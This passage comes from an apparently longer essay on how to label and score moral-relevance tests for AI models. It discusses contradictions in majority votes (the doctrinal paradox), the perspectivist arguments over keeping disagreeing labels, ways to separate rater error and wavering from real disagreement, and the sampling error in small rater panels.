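Rater 1 thinks neither age nor parenthood matters and would refuse bail to all three applicants. Rater 2 thinks age is irrelevant but would grant bail to a parent. Rater 3 thinks parenthood is irrelevant but would grant bail to an older man. In the table, "alike" means the rater sees no relevant difference between two applicants.

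| | x | y | z | x and y | y and z | x and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | refuse | refuse | refuse | alike | alike | alike |
| Rater 2 | refuse | refuse | grant | alike | different | different |
| Rater 3 | refuse | grant | grant | different | alike | different |
| Majority | refuse | refuse | grant | alike | alike | different |

Each rater's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers conflict. The majority says that x and y must be treated alike and that y and z must be treated alike, yet two of the three raters see a relevant difference between x and z. Suppose the test set contains invariance tests for x and y and for y and z, and a sensitivity test that expects the verdict to change between x and z. A model that passes both invariance tests gives x, y and z the same verdict, so it fails the sensitivity test. No model can pass all three tests, and a model that copied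 any one rater perfectly would pass exactly two.

The problem remains if a model follows the majority's verdict on each case instead of the majority's view on relevance. Two raters would refuse y and two would grant z, so the model would refuse y and grant z, although only rater 2 wants the verdict to change between them.

The contradiction arises only if the tester expects different verdicts for x and z. If their label means only that the difference is relevant, a model may weigh it and still reach the same verdict for both. The same three majorities can also arise when the applicants differ only in age, at 20, 30 and 40. One rater sees no relevant difference between any of them, another draws a line between 20 and 30, and the last draws it between 30 and 40.

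Legal scholars call this pattern the doctrinal paradox. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example from that literature in which three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge finds both, another finds a contract but no breach, and the last finds a breach but no valid contract. Two of the three judges affirm each condition, but only one finds the defendant liable, so the outcome depends on whether the court counts votes on the conditions or on the conclusion. The judges' votes match those of the three raters if "valid contract" is replaced with "x and y are alike" and "breach" with "y and z are alike".

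List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma, because a group must choose between following its members on every question and being consistent. They prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule that accepts any consistent set of individual views, counts all people equally and treats all questions the same way can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

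In another of their examples, three employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment, and all three reject the plan although a majority accepts each of its three premises. The same thing can happen in an invariance test when the second version of a case changes three features at once. Suppose each of three raters considers a different change relevant. The majority then labels each change irrelevant, though every rater sees a relevant difference between the two versions. A test builder who gets approval for added details one by one and then adds them all together could therefore label the combined difference irrelevant when no rater agrees.

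Testers can avoid the contradiction, but only by giving something up. The solutions that List and Pettit describe all have counterparts in test building. A tester can collect votes only on single features and deduce the rest, which would label x and z alike, against two of the three raters. A tester can also let one person decide, or keep only the labels with very high support and leave out the other pairs. With $k$ linked questions, requiring more than $(k-1)/k$ of the votes rules out contradictions. For the three pairs of applicants, that means more than two thirds. Since every majority in the table is exactly two thirds, no pair would get a label. For ten linked pairs, the threshold would be above 90 percent.

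Another theorem gives an even starker result. Treating cases alike sorts them into classes, so if x belongs with y and y belongs with z, then x belongs with z. Mathematicians call a relation with this property, along with two more obvious ones, an equivalence relation. *Aggregation of equivalence relations* (Fishburn and Rubinstein, 1986) is about how to merge several ways of sorting the same items into one. It requires the merged sorting to agree with the individual ones when these are unanimous, and its treatment of any two items to depend only on how the individual sortings treat those two.

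The only rules that meet both conditions pick a fixed subset of the sortings and put two items together when every sorting in that subset does. In Fishburn and Rubinstein's setting, each sorting comes from an attribute of the items, but it can come from a rater instead. If the subset is a single rater's sorting, that rater decides every case. If all raters are to count equally, the subset has to include the whole panel, so one dissenter is enough to remove an invariance test. In the ventilator survey by Chan and colleagues, some raters gave weight to a patient's minority race, so a tester following a unanimity rule could not have treated race as irrelevant.

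How often majorities contradict one another depends on the raters. List and Pettit report that no contradiction arises if an odd number of raters can be lined up so that, on every question, all who say yes are on one side and all who say no are on the other. The majority's answers are then those of the rater in the middle. Raters would line up this way if they ranked the features in the same order of importance and differed only in how many they counted as relevant, so that, for example, everyone who counts parenthood also counts age. Raters might do this for bail, since liberals and conservatives ranked the features of defendants in nearly the same order in the 2022 survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. But group averages can follow the same order when individuals do not, so testers would have to check their own raters' answers.

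### Whether the method changes which system wins

Many people use a benchmark only to see which AI system is better, so a flawed label matters to them only if it changes the order. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) examined this by comparing majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method and their own method on four collections of human ratings of AI systems. Their method estimates each rater's error pattern much as Dawid and Skene's does, but then gives partial credit instead of choosing the most probable label. If an answer has a probability of 0.6 of being correct, 0.3 of being partly correct and 0.1 of being wrong, it earns 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75 points.

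Raters disagreed most about MT-Bench, a set of questions for chatbots. The 65 annotators had judged six systems from 2023 or earlier and were unanimous on only 16.6 percent of the responses. The new method raised Vicuna-13B's score from 0.478 to 0.622, but all six systems kept their ranks. Bonagiri and colleagues then repeated the ranking with random subsets of the annotators. The average standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.26 under majority voting and 0.20 under the new method, a modest improvement.

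The other collections provide less evidence. The ones on abusive conversations and on the accuracy of summaries each compared only two systems, and the order was always the same. The last, on medical summaries, contained 39 summaries by six systems and had two annotators. Five of the six systems changed rank between majority voting and the new method, but majority voting was slightly steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.50 against 0.59. With four to eight summaries per system, neither ranking is very reliable.

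Bonagiri and colleagues overstate their case when they argue that majority voting is inherently unstable because its ranking can change whenever one item's label depends on a single vote. Their own proof sketch also requires the systems' scores to be close. Majority voting was perfectly stable on the abusive conversations, even though annotators were unanimous on only 78.4 percent of the responses. In their simulations, where the true order was known, majority voting still ranked the systems with 98.8 percent accuracy when 40 percent of the simulated annotators were adversarial, compared with 99.8 percent for the new method.

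These results are mildly reassuring to someone who only wants to know which of several models flips less, though none of the four collections concerns moral relevance. They are less reassuring to someone who reads a flip rate of 15 percent as a measure of how often a model goes wrong, because the scores themselves moved by up to 0.14 on MT-Bench. The new method also keeps Dawid and Skene's assumption that there is a hidden correct answer and that raters err independently about it. It would therefore still count Miriam's view of parenthood as an error pattern, and Bonagiri and colleagues warn that such models, if misapplied, "could obscure genuine minority perspectives".

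## Data perspectivism and the arguments for and against it

A majority vote drops the answer of Miriam, the rater who thinks parenthood should always count in a bail decision, and Dawid and Skene's method treats her as unreliable. Data perspectivists would keep her answer. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argue that machine learning developers in general should move away from datasets with one majority answer per item, towards methods that use the opinions of everyone who labelled the data. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) published a revised version under the same title. Their examples come mostly from language and medicine, so the argument needs checking before anyone applies it to relevance judgments.

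*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) is a forerunner of data perspectivism. Aroyo and Welty asked online workers which medical relation, such as "treats" or "causes", a sentence expressed between two terms. One sentence mentioned that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War and that people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Workers disagreed about it, because a careful reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus although the sentence doesn't state it. They agreed about a sentence that plainly called antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. Aroyo and Welty concluded that disagreement carries information about the sentence. For each sentence, they recorded how many workers chose each relation, and they called the result "crowd truth".

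### A weak and a strong form

Basile and colleagues distinguish two forms of perspectivism. In the weak form, researchers collect many judgments of each item but may still merge them into one label. This includes meetings where every expert can speak before the group settles on an answer. In the strong form, researchers keep all the judgments when they train or test a model. A tester who asks a hundred people whether Anika's nursing job is relevant and then stores only the label "irrelevant" is a perspectivist in the weak sense.

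The weak form can discard a lot of disagreement. In one of its methods, the qualified majority, the tester asks at least 12 raters, keeps the majority's label if the majority is statistically significant, and otherwise drops the item. The share of raters who must agree falls as the tester asks more people. With two possible answers and the usual two-sided 5 percent threshold, it takes 10 of 12 raters, 61 of 100, or about 53 percent of 1,000. This is because the significance test only checks whether an evenly divided population could easily have produced such a majority by chance, not whether the minority is mistaken. Anika's pair, with 70 raters on one side and 30 on the other, would pass, and the tester would discard the 30 raters' labels.

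*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) defines the terms a little differently, with weak perspectivism meaning only the collection and analysis of disaggregated labels. On either definition, only the strong form changes how a tester scores a flip.

Basile and colleagues suggest choosing between the forms of perspectivism by how much people agree on a phenomenon, on a spectrum from those nearly everyone labels alike to those that divide people. But low agreement does not show that there is no right answer. They cite a kappa of only 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides, where each tumour has a definite grade that is hard to see. For relevance judgments, a tester needs to know why people disagree as well as how much.

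### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the strong form rests on three premises:

1. Raters disagree partly for reasons other than error.
2. Merging their answers erases those reasons.
3. An evaluation should not reward a model for matching an answer that many reasonable people reject.

Basile and colleagues support the claim about error by listing other causes of disagreement, including ambiguous items, complex tasks, phenomena that change over time, overconfidence and chance variation in judgment. Several of these are themselves errors, since an overconfident rater is still wrong. The evidence from ambiguous sentences also does not apply well to relevance. Readers of the Patel family's story all understand that Anika is a nurse but disagree about what follows from that. The ventilator survey by Chan and colleagues is better evidence, because its raters split over whether a low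 chance of survival should raise or lower a patient's priority. Some may have misread the scale, but that is unlikely to explain the whole split, because both positions are familiar in medical ethics. The premise requires only some disagreement of this kind, so it seems to hold.

Merging erases the reasons, the margin of the vote and the identity of the dissenters. The strong form only partly repairs this, because it keeps people's answers but not their reasons. Suppose one reader treats Anika's nursing as a duty and another treats it as an excuse. If both say that it should count without changing the verdict, they fall into the same group of 18 even in fully disaggregated data. A tester who wants their reasons has to ask for them. As a step in this direction, Basile and colleagues recommend recording each rater's confidence and sometimes how difficult or relevant the rater found the case.

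The premise about evaluation matters most, but it is not always true. Even if 40 percent of raters disagreed with the U.S. sentencing guidelines' neutrality as to sex, a test of whether a model follows the guidelines should still reward the model for ignoring sex. The premise holds when the tester has only the raters' answers to go on. A single label then makes a majority opinion look like an established fact. Basile and colleagues object to this when they warn against legitimising the majority's view in seemingly objective advice.

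A relevance label also differs from most labels because it works as an instruction, fixing which differences the model must ignore. In Aroyo and Welty's task, a label described what a sentence expressed. A vote of 51 out of 100 is a poor basis for a description, and a worse one for an instruction that the other 49 people have reason to dispute. The argument for strong perspectivism is therefore good for Anika's nursing job, where no rule settles relevance, and weak for a defendant's sex, where the guidelines do.

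### Sincerity and truth

One objection to perspectivism is that a survey shows what people think, not what matters. Valette (2024) makes a version of this objection in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, where he accuses perspectivists of mistaking sincerity for truth. He argues that an annotator's sincere answer is a fact about the annotator's psychology, not about the annotated text. Similarly, when 70 raters say that the nursing makes no difference, the tester learns only what those 70 people think.

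Valette's criticism fairly applies to Aroyo and Welty, who claim that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and most closely related to agreement. Their experiments do not show this. They report that medical experts marked causal relations that a sentence did not express because the experts knew them to be true, which makes sense only if there are medical facts apart from what readers agree on. But perspectivists don't need the claim, because a tester can believe that there is a right answer about Anika and still record that people disagree about it.

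The objection also applies to gold labels, because a majority label is a survey result with the minority removed. A tester who reports the share of raters who chose each label claims less than one who reports only the majority label. Under the objection, neither tester can call a flip wrong simply because most raters dislike it. That conclusion needs a legal or moral argument, however many raters agree.

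Valette's own remedy is to have people make fewer, slower and better-paid judgments about larger pieces of text. He points out that a rater's answer may depend on whether she is tired, hungry or worried, and that crowdsourced labelling is tedious, badly paid work. In a test of relevance, his remedy might mean having a small group discuss whole cases. The group would probably give better reasons than a hundred people filling in a form, but it could also silence its shyer members. Basile and colleagues argue that perspectivism benefits such people because it gives a voice to those who are intimidated by collective debates.

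### Prejudiced answers

Suppose 5% of raters say that a defendant's race should lengthen the sentence. If the tester keeps their answers and gives each answer credit in proportion to the share of raters who chose it, a model that sentences Black defendants more harshly gets a little credit for it.

Perspectivists can reply that recording a view does not oblige anyone to accept it, and that the tester can set limits on which disagreements count. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) are sympathetic to perspectivism but critical of how researchers practise it. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, they give the example of a painting of a bird, which an annotator might reasonably label "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". They complain that researchers usually leave such limits unstated, even for contested notions like toxicity, which makes the limits hard to find and harder to challenge.

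Statistics cannot determine which rater disagreement to keep. Fleisig and colleagues separate two meanings of "bias" that researchers tend to confuse. A rater is statistically biased if her answers are far from the average, and socially biased if she is prejudiced. A member of an affected community may give unusual answers because she understands the case better, and the average answer may then be the prejudiced one.

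Aroyo and Welty's own filter marks a worker as low quality if he regularly disagrees with the crowd and generally agrees with no other worker. This is sensible for catching people who click at random, but it can do badly on moral questions. It would remove Miriam if nobody shared her view of parenthood, and it could keep the five raters who want harsher sentences for Black defendants, because they agree with one another. To exclude those five, the tester has to look at what they said and judge it unacceptable. The tester still has to make that decision if the disaggregated labels are kept, but other people can then see it and reverse it.

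### One verdict from many answers

A test set can keep disagreeing labels even when the final decision must be a single verdict, as when a judge grants or refuses bail. Frenda and colleagues describe a method that trains a model to predict each annotator's label separately and takes the majority only at the last step. Courts similarly publish dissenting opinions beside a binding judgment. Fleisig and colleagues add that free societies regularly find fair terms of cooperation without first getting everyone to agree.

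They also suggest that a system with a wide range of possible outputs can sometimes satisfy people who seem to disagree. If one person prefers a concise answer and another prefers a non-discriminatory one, a single answer can be both. This only partly applies to bail. Releasing a defendant on the condition that he reports to the police may satisfy both a rater who would have refused bail and one who would have granted it. But no single rule can satisfy both a rater who thinks age should count and one who thinks it must not.

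The reply also leaves open which verdict a model should give when 30 people in a hundred would take the nursing into account. According to Fleisig and colleagues, researchers still lack good measures of a single output's quality other than its closeness to the merged label.

### Who gets asked

The choice of raters can determine a relevance label. For bail, for instance, the share of raters who call a factor irrelevant partly reflects their politics. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of practice from "democratic", in which everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven", in which the researcher asks only people with relevant knowledge or experience. A medical task needs doctors, while setting a community's norms needs the whole community. Fleisig and colleagues urge researchers to choose a point on this range openly instead of defaulting to a majority vote of whoever signed up.

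Basile and colleagues recommend at least 12 raters for a yes-or-no question, which is reasonable for finding a clear majority but far too few for estimating the share of people who give each answer. If 70 percent of a population call a feature irrelevant, the share in a random panel of 12 will fall within about 26 percentage points of that figure about 95 percent of the time. With a panel of 100, the margin is about 9 points. Aroyo and Welty found that 15 workers per sentence were enough for stable results, but they were counting medical relations across a whole set of sentences, and the share for a single pair varies more.

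Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, likewise say that representative samples need dozens or even hundreds of annotators per item. They mention a study of toxic language that recruited 641 people and could afford to show them only 15 texts. A tester with a fixed budget must choose between many pairs with unreliable shares and a few pairs with reliable ones.

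Perspectivists can fairly reply that majority labels depend just as much on the choice of raters and make that dependence harder to see. If a dataset includes each rater's answers and background, another researcher can reweight the answers. Reweighting works only for groups that the tester recruited and asked about. Frenda and colleagues found that only a few of the datasets they surveyed reported annotators' social and demographic background.

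The usual questions about background may also be the wrong ones. Fleisig and colleagues report that race helped predict disagreement about hate speech, while gender and education did not. Whether people considered toxic content online a problem was a strong predictor. For bail, a question about politics or about having attended a bail hearing would probably be more useful than one about age. But Fleisig and colleagues warn that detailed questions threaten raters' privacy and that repeatedly asking small minorities for their views burdens them.

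### When a test author may impose a rule

A test author may want to know whether a model applies a rule, such as a company policy or a statute, rather than what people think. Röttger and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two paradigms of annotation. In the descriptive paradigm, annotators give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a survey of beliefs. In the prescriptive paradigm, annotators apply one belief, which the researcher has written into guidelines. Frenda and colleagues place perspectivist annotation in the descriptive paradigm.

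To show the contrast, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts to label as hateful or not. The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The prescriptive group said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition.

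| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce. It rose sharply with detailed guidelines but stayed low in the control group, which had only a short definition. This suggests that the control group mostly relied on personal opinion. Testers who collect relevance labels by asking whether a feature is "morally irrelevant", with a one-line definition, will probably get opinions too, even though the question's wording makes the answers look like applications of a standard.

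The experiment shows only that people could follow the guidelines, not that the guidelines were right. Aroyo and Welty had already argued that detailed guidelines remove disagreement without improving quality, because they force annotators to make choices they may not think valid. In one of their examples, a sentence about Monica Lewinsky says that she came "here" to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital. An earlier project's guidelines told annotators to assume that geographical relations are static, and by that rule the sentence places her in the capital. This is no objection in principle to the prescriptive paradigm, which defines quality as applying the rule correctly, but a bad rule can still produce excellent agreement.

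Perspectivists should therefore concede that a test author may impose a rule. If a sentencing commission wants to check that a model ignores sex, a rater who thinks that sex ought to matter is answering a different question. A flip on such a test shows that the model departed from the rule. Röttger and colleagues consider neither paradigm superior, but they see an advantage in guidelines because anyone can read the imposed belief and challenge it. Someone must still decide which belief to write down, and Röttger and colleagues warn that this can shut out minority views if the people who hold them have no part in the process.

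When test authors label a feature irrelevant because it seems so to them, without writing down a rule or surveying anyone, they produce what Röttger and colleagues call an undesirable middle ground. Such data neither captures a range of beliefs nor applies one belief consistently. A better design for moral and legal tests would combine the two paradigms by imposing a rule where a legal text supplies one, surveying raters where none does, and marking which method was used for each pair. For bail, a rule could cover race and sex, while raters judged parenthood. Rules have gaps, however, as with a defendant's occupation in bribery cases, so some pairs would have to move from one group to the other.

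### Where the field stands

Perspectivism is now a recognisable but young research programme in NLP. Nearly all the 37 works that Frenda and colleagues reviewed date from 2020 or later, and more than half of the datasets concerned hate speech and other undesirable language. They found evaluation and explanation the least developed areas, partly because benchmarks and metrics are difficult to rebuild around multiple answers. Fleisig and colleagues, citing a 2022 review, note that most perspectivist papers still scored their models against merged labels, which weakens the case for keeping individual raters' labels.

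*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveyed more than 120 works and found that researchers have moved from predicting one consensus label to predicting the labels of individual annotators, then of groups, and most recently the whole distribution of answers, though few systems do this yet. Outside this literature, researchers still fall into what Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) call a "consensus trap", treating human disagreement as technical noise. Their review covered research on data annotation published from 2020 to 2025 at seven leading conferences.

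Xu and Jurgens also find that most fairness studies in this field are descriptive. Researchers report that a model predicts one group's answers better than another's, but don't specify what result would be fair. Xu and Jurgens say that choosing whose perspectives to keep is a value judgment, and they caution that recorded disagreement may include confusion and fatigue along with real differences of view. Researchers have made more progress on how to keep a distribution of answers than on what to use it for.

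### Three ways to read the same answers

The answers about Anika (70 for no difference, 12 for a changed verdict, 18 for some weight) can be read as evidence about the right answer, as a fair hearing for the people affected, or as a plain description of opinion. How a tester may use the numbers depends on the reading.

If the answers are evidence, the tester should prefer raters who are likely to be right, may weight them by reliability, and may eventually merge their answers. This reading fits the weak form of perspectivism better than the strong one. It also means the tester can't treat the share of raters who gave an answer as the probability that it is right. Suppose a question had two possible answers, equally likely at first, and each of 100 raters independently had a 70 percent chance of being right. A 70–30 split would then put the odds in favour of the majority's answer at more than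 a hundred trillion to one. Hardly anyone would be that sure about Anika, so the assumptions behind the calculation must be wrong for cases like hers. A cautious tester might still take near-unanimity as good evidence that a feature is irrelevant.

If the purpose of collecting answers is to give people a hearing, the tester should recruit the people whom the verdicts affect, whether or not they are experts, and must record who gave which answer. Giving a small group extra weight can then be legitimate. Suppose that ten of the hundred raters have looked after an ageing relative, and that only three of them call the nursing irrelevant, compared with 67 of the other 90. The share of all raters who call it irrelevant is 0.70, but if the tester gives the two groups equal weight, it falls to 0.52. Nothing in the data shows which figure is correct. The tester has to argue that carers have a special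 claim to be heard about care, and a reader can reject that argument. Even if the argument holds, it does not give carers a veto, so a model's verdict may go against their view, provided the tester has counted their objection.

If the raters' answers are read as a description of what people think, the tester needs a representative sample of a named population and should report the sampling error. The tester can then say, for example, that a model changed its verdict on a pair where 12 percent of that population would want a change. This is the safest of the three readings because it assumes neither that moral questions have right answers nor that anyone has a claim to be heard. It also supports the least criticism of a model. The tester would still have to show that the 12 percent are mistaken, or cite a rule that settles the case against them, before calling the changed verdict an error.

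## Separating error and changeable answers from real disagreement

A tester who reports that 12 percent of a population would want Anika's nursing job to change the verdict assumes that the raters who gave that answer hold that view. Some of them may have clicked the wrong button or pictured a different case, and others might answer differently next week. Under prescriptive annotation, any answer that departs from the written rule is an error. A tester who asks for raters' own opinions has no such rule and must find errors in other ways.

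### Four raters with the same answer

Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, trace disagreement to three sources. The first is individual differences among raters, who vary a little on matters of fact and much more on opinions and values. The second is stimulus characteristics, since an item's wording may be ambiguous or allow more than one correct label. The third is context, since the same person may answer differently as her state of mind changes or her attention slips. It helps to split context into attention slips and changes of mind, because the two call for different treatment.

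Four hypothetical raters think Anika does nothing wrong by skipping the ritual, but all say that her nursing job should change that verdict. Daniel's answer is careless. He meant to choose "no difference" but hit the wrong button, and he would withdraw the answer if he saw it again. Lena's answer comes from a vague case. The vignette doesn't say what kind of nurse Anika is, and Lena's answer depends on her assumption that Anika works on a ward for the elderly. Samuel's answer is changeable. He finds the question close and gave the opposite answer last week, though he has learned nothing new since. Grace's answer reflects a stable difference of value. She believes that people trained in care owe it to their own relatives first. She would say so on any day, and she would still disagree with most raters if they all pictured the same Anika.

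In the data these are four identical entries, and each adds the same amount to the change share.

| Rater | Source of the answer | What reveals it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Carelessness | Attention checks, a chance to correct the answer | Remove it |
| Lena | A vague case | Her written reason | Rewrite the case and ask again |
| Samuel | A changeable answer | The same question on another day | Keep all his answers, each with part of a vote |
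| Grace | A stable difference of value | The same answer and reason on another day | Keep it |

Samuel is the hardest to classify. His wavering isn't a mistake, and a tester who dropped him would keep only people with firm views. If he wants the verdict changed half the time, the tester can count him as half a vote for change. Lena's answer is reasonable, but it applies to a different case. A tester using real court files can't rewrite them, and should record that raters filled a gap in the file in different ways.

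### Catching careless answers

An attention check is a question that anyone who reads it will answer correctly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In two of every 60 cases, one patient would lose years of life from the transplant. If participants gave that patient the kidney, the researchers discarded all their answers from that session. In the second study, participants also had to confirm each choice in a window. For each repeated case, they went back less than 2 percent of the time, so wrong clicks were probably rare, or at least rarely noticed.

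A pair with two identical versions would be a good check for rater error in relevance judgments, since no rater can sensibly want the verdict to change. Screening raters with a question about whether race should affect a criminal sentence would instead remove people for their opinions.

Undetected careless answers do the most harm where raters nearly agree. Suppose one rater in ten picks among the three possible answers at random. For Anika's nursing, the irrelevance share falls from 0.70 to 0.66 and the change share rises from 0.12 to 0.14, which hardly matters. But if nobody thinks the ticking clock in her story should change the verdict, the change share for the clock rises from 0 to 0.03, and a reader may conclude that three people in a hundred think it should.

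### Asking the same person again

Suppose a survey finds a change share of 0.3. This could mean that 30 percent of people would always want the verdict to change and the rest never would, or that everyone is unsure and wants a change three times in ten. A one-off survey produces the same soft label in both cases. If the tester asks everybody twice, nobody in the first population switches, but 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42 percent of people in the second do. The tester can therefore tell the cases apart by comparing how often two people give different answers with how often one person changes her answer.

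NLP researchers rarely check whether raters agree with themselves. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers in the field and found 56 that reported such a check. They had 16 online workers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as spotting offensive language, and label them again two weeks later. Workers changed their own label about 26 percent of the time, and two different workers disagreed about 33 percent of the time. If the two sessions were independent, stable differences between people would account for the remaining 7 points or so, less than a quarter of the disagreement between workers. The researchers had picked texts on which earlier raters disagreed, and none of the tasks concerned moral relevance, so this fraction may not apply to relevance labels.

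In their kidney experiment, Boerstler and colleagues repeated the same six cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They changed the order of the patients and their features to make participants less likely to recognise the cases. They designed three cases to be easy and three to be controversial. Nineteen people in the first study and 52 in the second gave enough answers to analyse. The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that matched that person's more frequent choice, so it ranges from 50 to 100 percent.

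Stability was about 99 percent on the easy cases. On the four cases that divided participants, it was between 86 and 90 percent, so people departed from their usual choice 10 to 14 percent of the time. (The abstract gives a wider range, 10 to 18 percent.) Only five of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly stable on all six cases. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8 to 20 percent of participants reversed their judgment.

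Inattention doesn't seem to explain the changes. On the controversial cases of the second study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, for example 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1. People were also less stable when the two patients scored nearly the same on the features they gave weight to. Samuel fits this pattern because he wavers when the considerations are close to balanced, so filtering out fast answers will not remove him.

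In one case, participants chose patient A 53 percent of the time, so two randomly chosen participants would disagree about half the time. Based on the reported average and spread of stability, two answers from the same person would differ about one time in five. By that estimate, roughly three fifths of the disagreement was stable, a much larger share than in the labelling tasks.

In another analysis in the same paper, which looks less favourable, the researchers fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions. In the second study, predictions matched in 80 percent of cases for models of the same person and 73 percent for models of different people. Boerstler and colleagues call this small gap surprising. However, much of the shortfall from 100 percent comes from the method, since predictions matched in only 89 percent of cases for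 models fitted to a simulated person who followed one fixed rule.

In a one-off survey, the effect of wavering depends on what the label is supposed to describe. Wavering does no harm if the label describes what people would say on a given day, because that day's wavering is part of what is being measured. If the label describes what people lean towards over time, wavering pulls the measured share towards one half. Suppose 30 percent of raters lean towards changing the verdict and every rater answers against their leaning 14 percent of the time. The survey will then find that 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.7 × 0.14, or about 36 percent, favour changing it. A narrow majority is even less secure. Boerstler and colleagues say that the 53 percent for patient A leaves it uncertain which patient people prefer.

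They advise asking once when preferences are likely to be clear or when 80 to 90 percent stability is good enough, and repeating the questions when the matter is serious and the cases are hard. Their samples were small and mostly American, and they asked for verdicts rather than relevance judgments. But a rater who decides whether a verdict should change must also consider the verdict, so similar wavering seems likely on close pairs. A simple precaution is to repeat a random tenth of the pairs two weeks later and report the share of answers that changed.

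### Written reasons and a second round

If Lena pictures a ward for the elderly every time she is asked, she will answer as consistently as Grace, so repeating the question will not tell them apart.

Abercrombie and colleagues proposed a matrix in which low agreement between raters combined with high agreement within each rater signals differing perspectives, while low agreement of both kinds signals an ambiguous or difficult item, or poor annotation. To test it, they had two experts sort the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward. The experts' categories showed no significant relation to either kind of agreement. But the experts also agreed little with each other (kappa between 0.02 and 0.47, depending on the task), so the test was weak, and nobody has yet shown that the matrix works.

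Raters' reasons give the tester more evidence for separating error from real disagreement. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate error from legitimate variation in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used 500 items on which earlier raters had disagreed. Four annotators chose one or more labels for each item and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, producing 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the explanations without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

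Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if the annotators who gave it no longer accept any of their own explanations for it. By this definition, 188 of the 500 items contained at least one error. Agreement among the four annotators, on a scale like kappa's, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when they counted only explanations that the annotators who wrote them still accepted, and to 0.69 when they counted only those that most of the other annotators accepted. Even then, items kept an average of 1.28 labels, so some disagreement remained.

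One item shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. According to the text, a newspaper price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the annotators had to judge whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator said yes, explaining "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", but later rejected that explanation, as did everyone else. This looks like the kind of slip Daniel made. Another said that the text contradicts the claim because it mentions cents and not dollars. She also withdrew her explanation, but two of her colleagues still thought it made sense. Under the definition, both labels are errors, though the second may be a plausible reading.

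That weakness is greater with moral questions. An annotator who rejects her own reason after reading other people's may have spotted a mistake, found a better argument, or just be wavering. The filter that relies on colleagues is riskier because it could bring back majority voting. If most raters think parenthood is irrelevant to bail, they may reject Miriam's reason for counting it even if she understands the case clearly.

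The tester can fix this by asking a different question in the second round. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked whether an explanation made sense for the label, which is better than asking whether people agreed with it. For relevance, a tester could ask whether the reason gets the facts of the case right and whether it supports the answer. Lena's reason gets the facts wrong, since the vignette mentions no ward. Miriam's and Grace's reasons pass, and the other raters can say so without sharing their views.

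The second round took each annotator about 15 hours, compared with 26 for the first. This increased the labour by more than half, but other researchers can reuse the data. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model of measurement error to the same dataset, because when the same people label in both rounds, researchers can estimate each item's difficulty separately from consistent differences between annotators.

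### How many raters a share needs

Even if every rater is careful and settled, a small panel can misstate the population's view. If $K$ randomly chosen raters answer and the true change share is $c$, the panel's share $\hat{c}$ varies around $c$ with

$$\text{variance} = \frac{c(1-c)}{K}$$

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the panel's share and the true one. At $c = 0.3$ it is about 0.20 for 5 raters and 0.065 for 50. A panel of five can only produce multiples of 0.2, so when the true share is 0.3 it will often report 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. The same formula holds for the irrelevance share.

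Majority labels are also subject to sampling error. If 60 percent of a population call a feature irrelevant, Condorcet's formula implies that a panel of five will reach the opposite majority about 32 percent of the time. The rate falls to about 15 percent with 25 raters and about 7 percent with 51.

A small panel also makes models look worse than they are. Suppose a tester asks a model what share of people would want the verdict to change, and scores its estimate $q$ by the squared distance from the panel's share. Because $\hat{c}$ scatters around $c$, the average score is

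$$E\big[(q-\hat{c})^2\big] = (q-c)^2 + \frac{c(1-c)}{K}$$

The last term measures the panel's sampling error and does not depend on the model. At $c = 0.3$ with five raters, it is 0.042. A model that predicted the true share exactly would therefore score 0.042 instead of 0. A model that was wrong by 0.2 on every pair would get about the same score against the true shares.

To correct for this, the tester can subtract an estimate of the extra term:

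$$\text{corrected score} = (q-\hat{c})^2 - \frac{\hat{c}(1-\hat{c})}{K-1}$$

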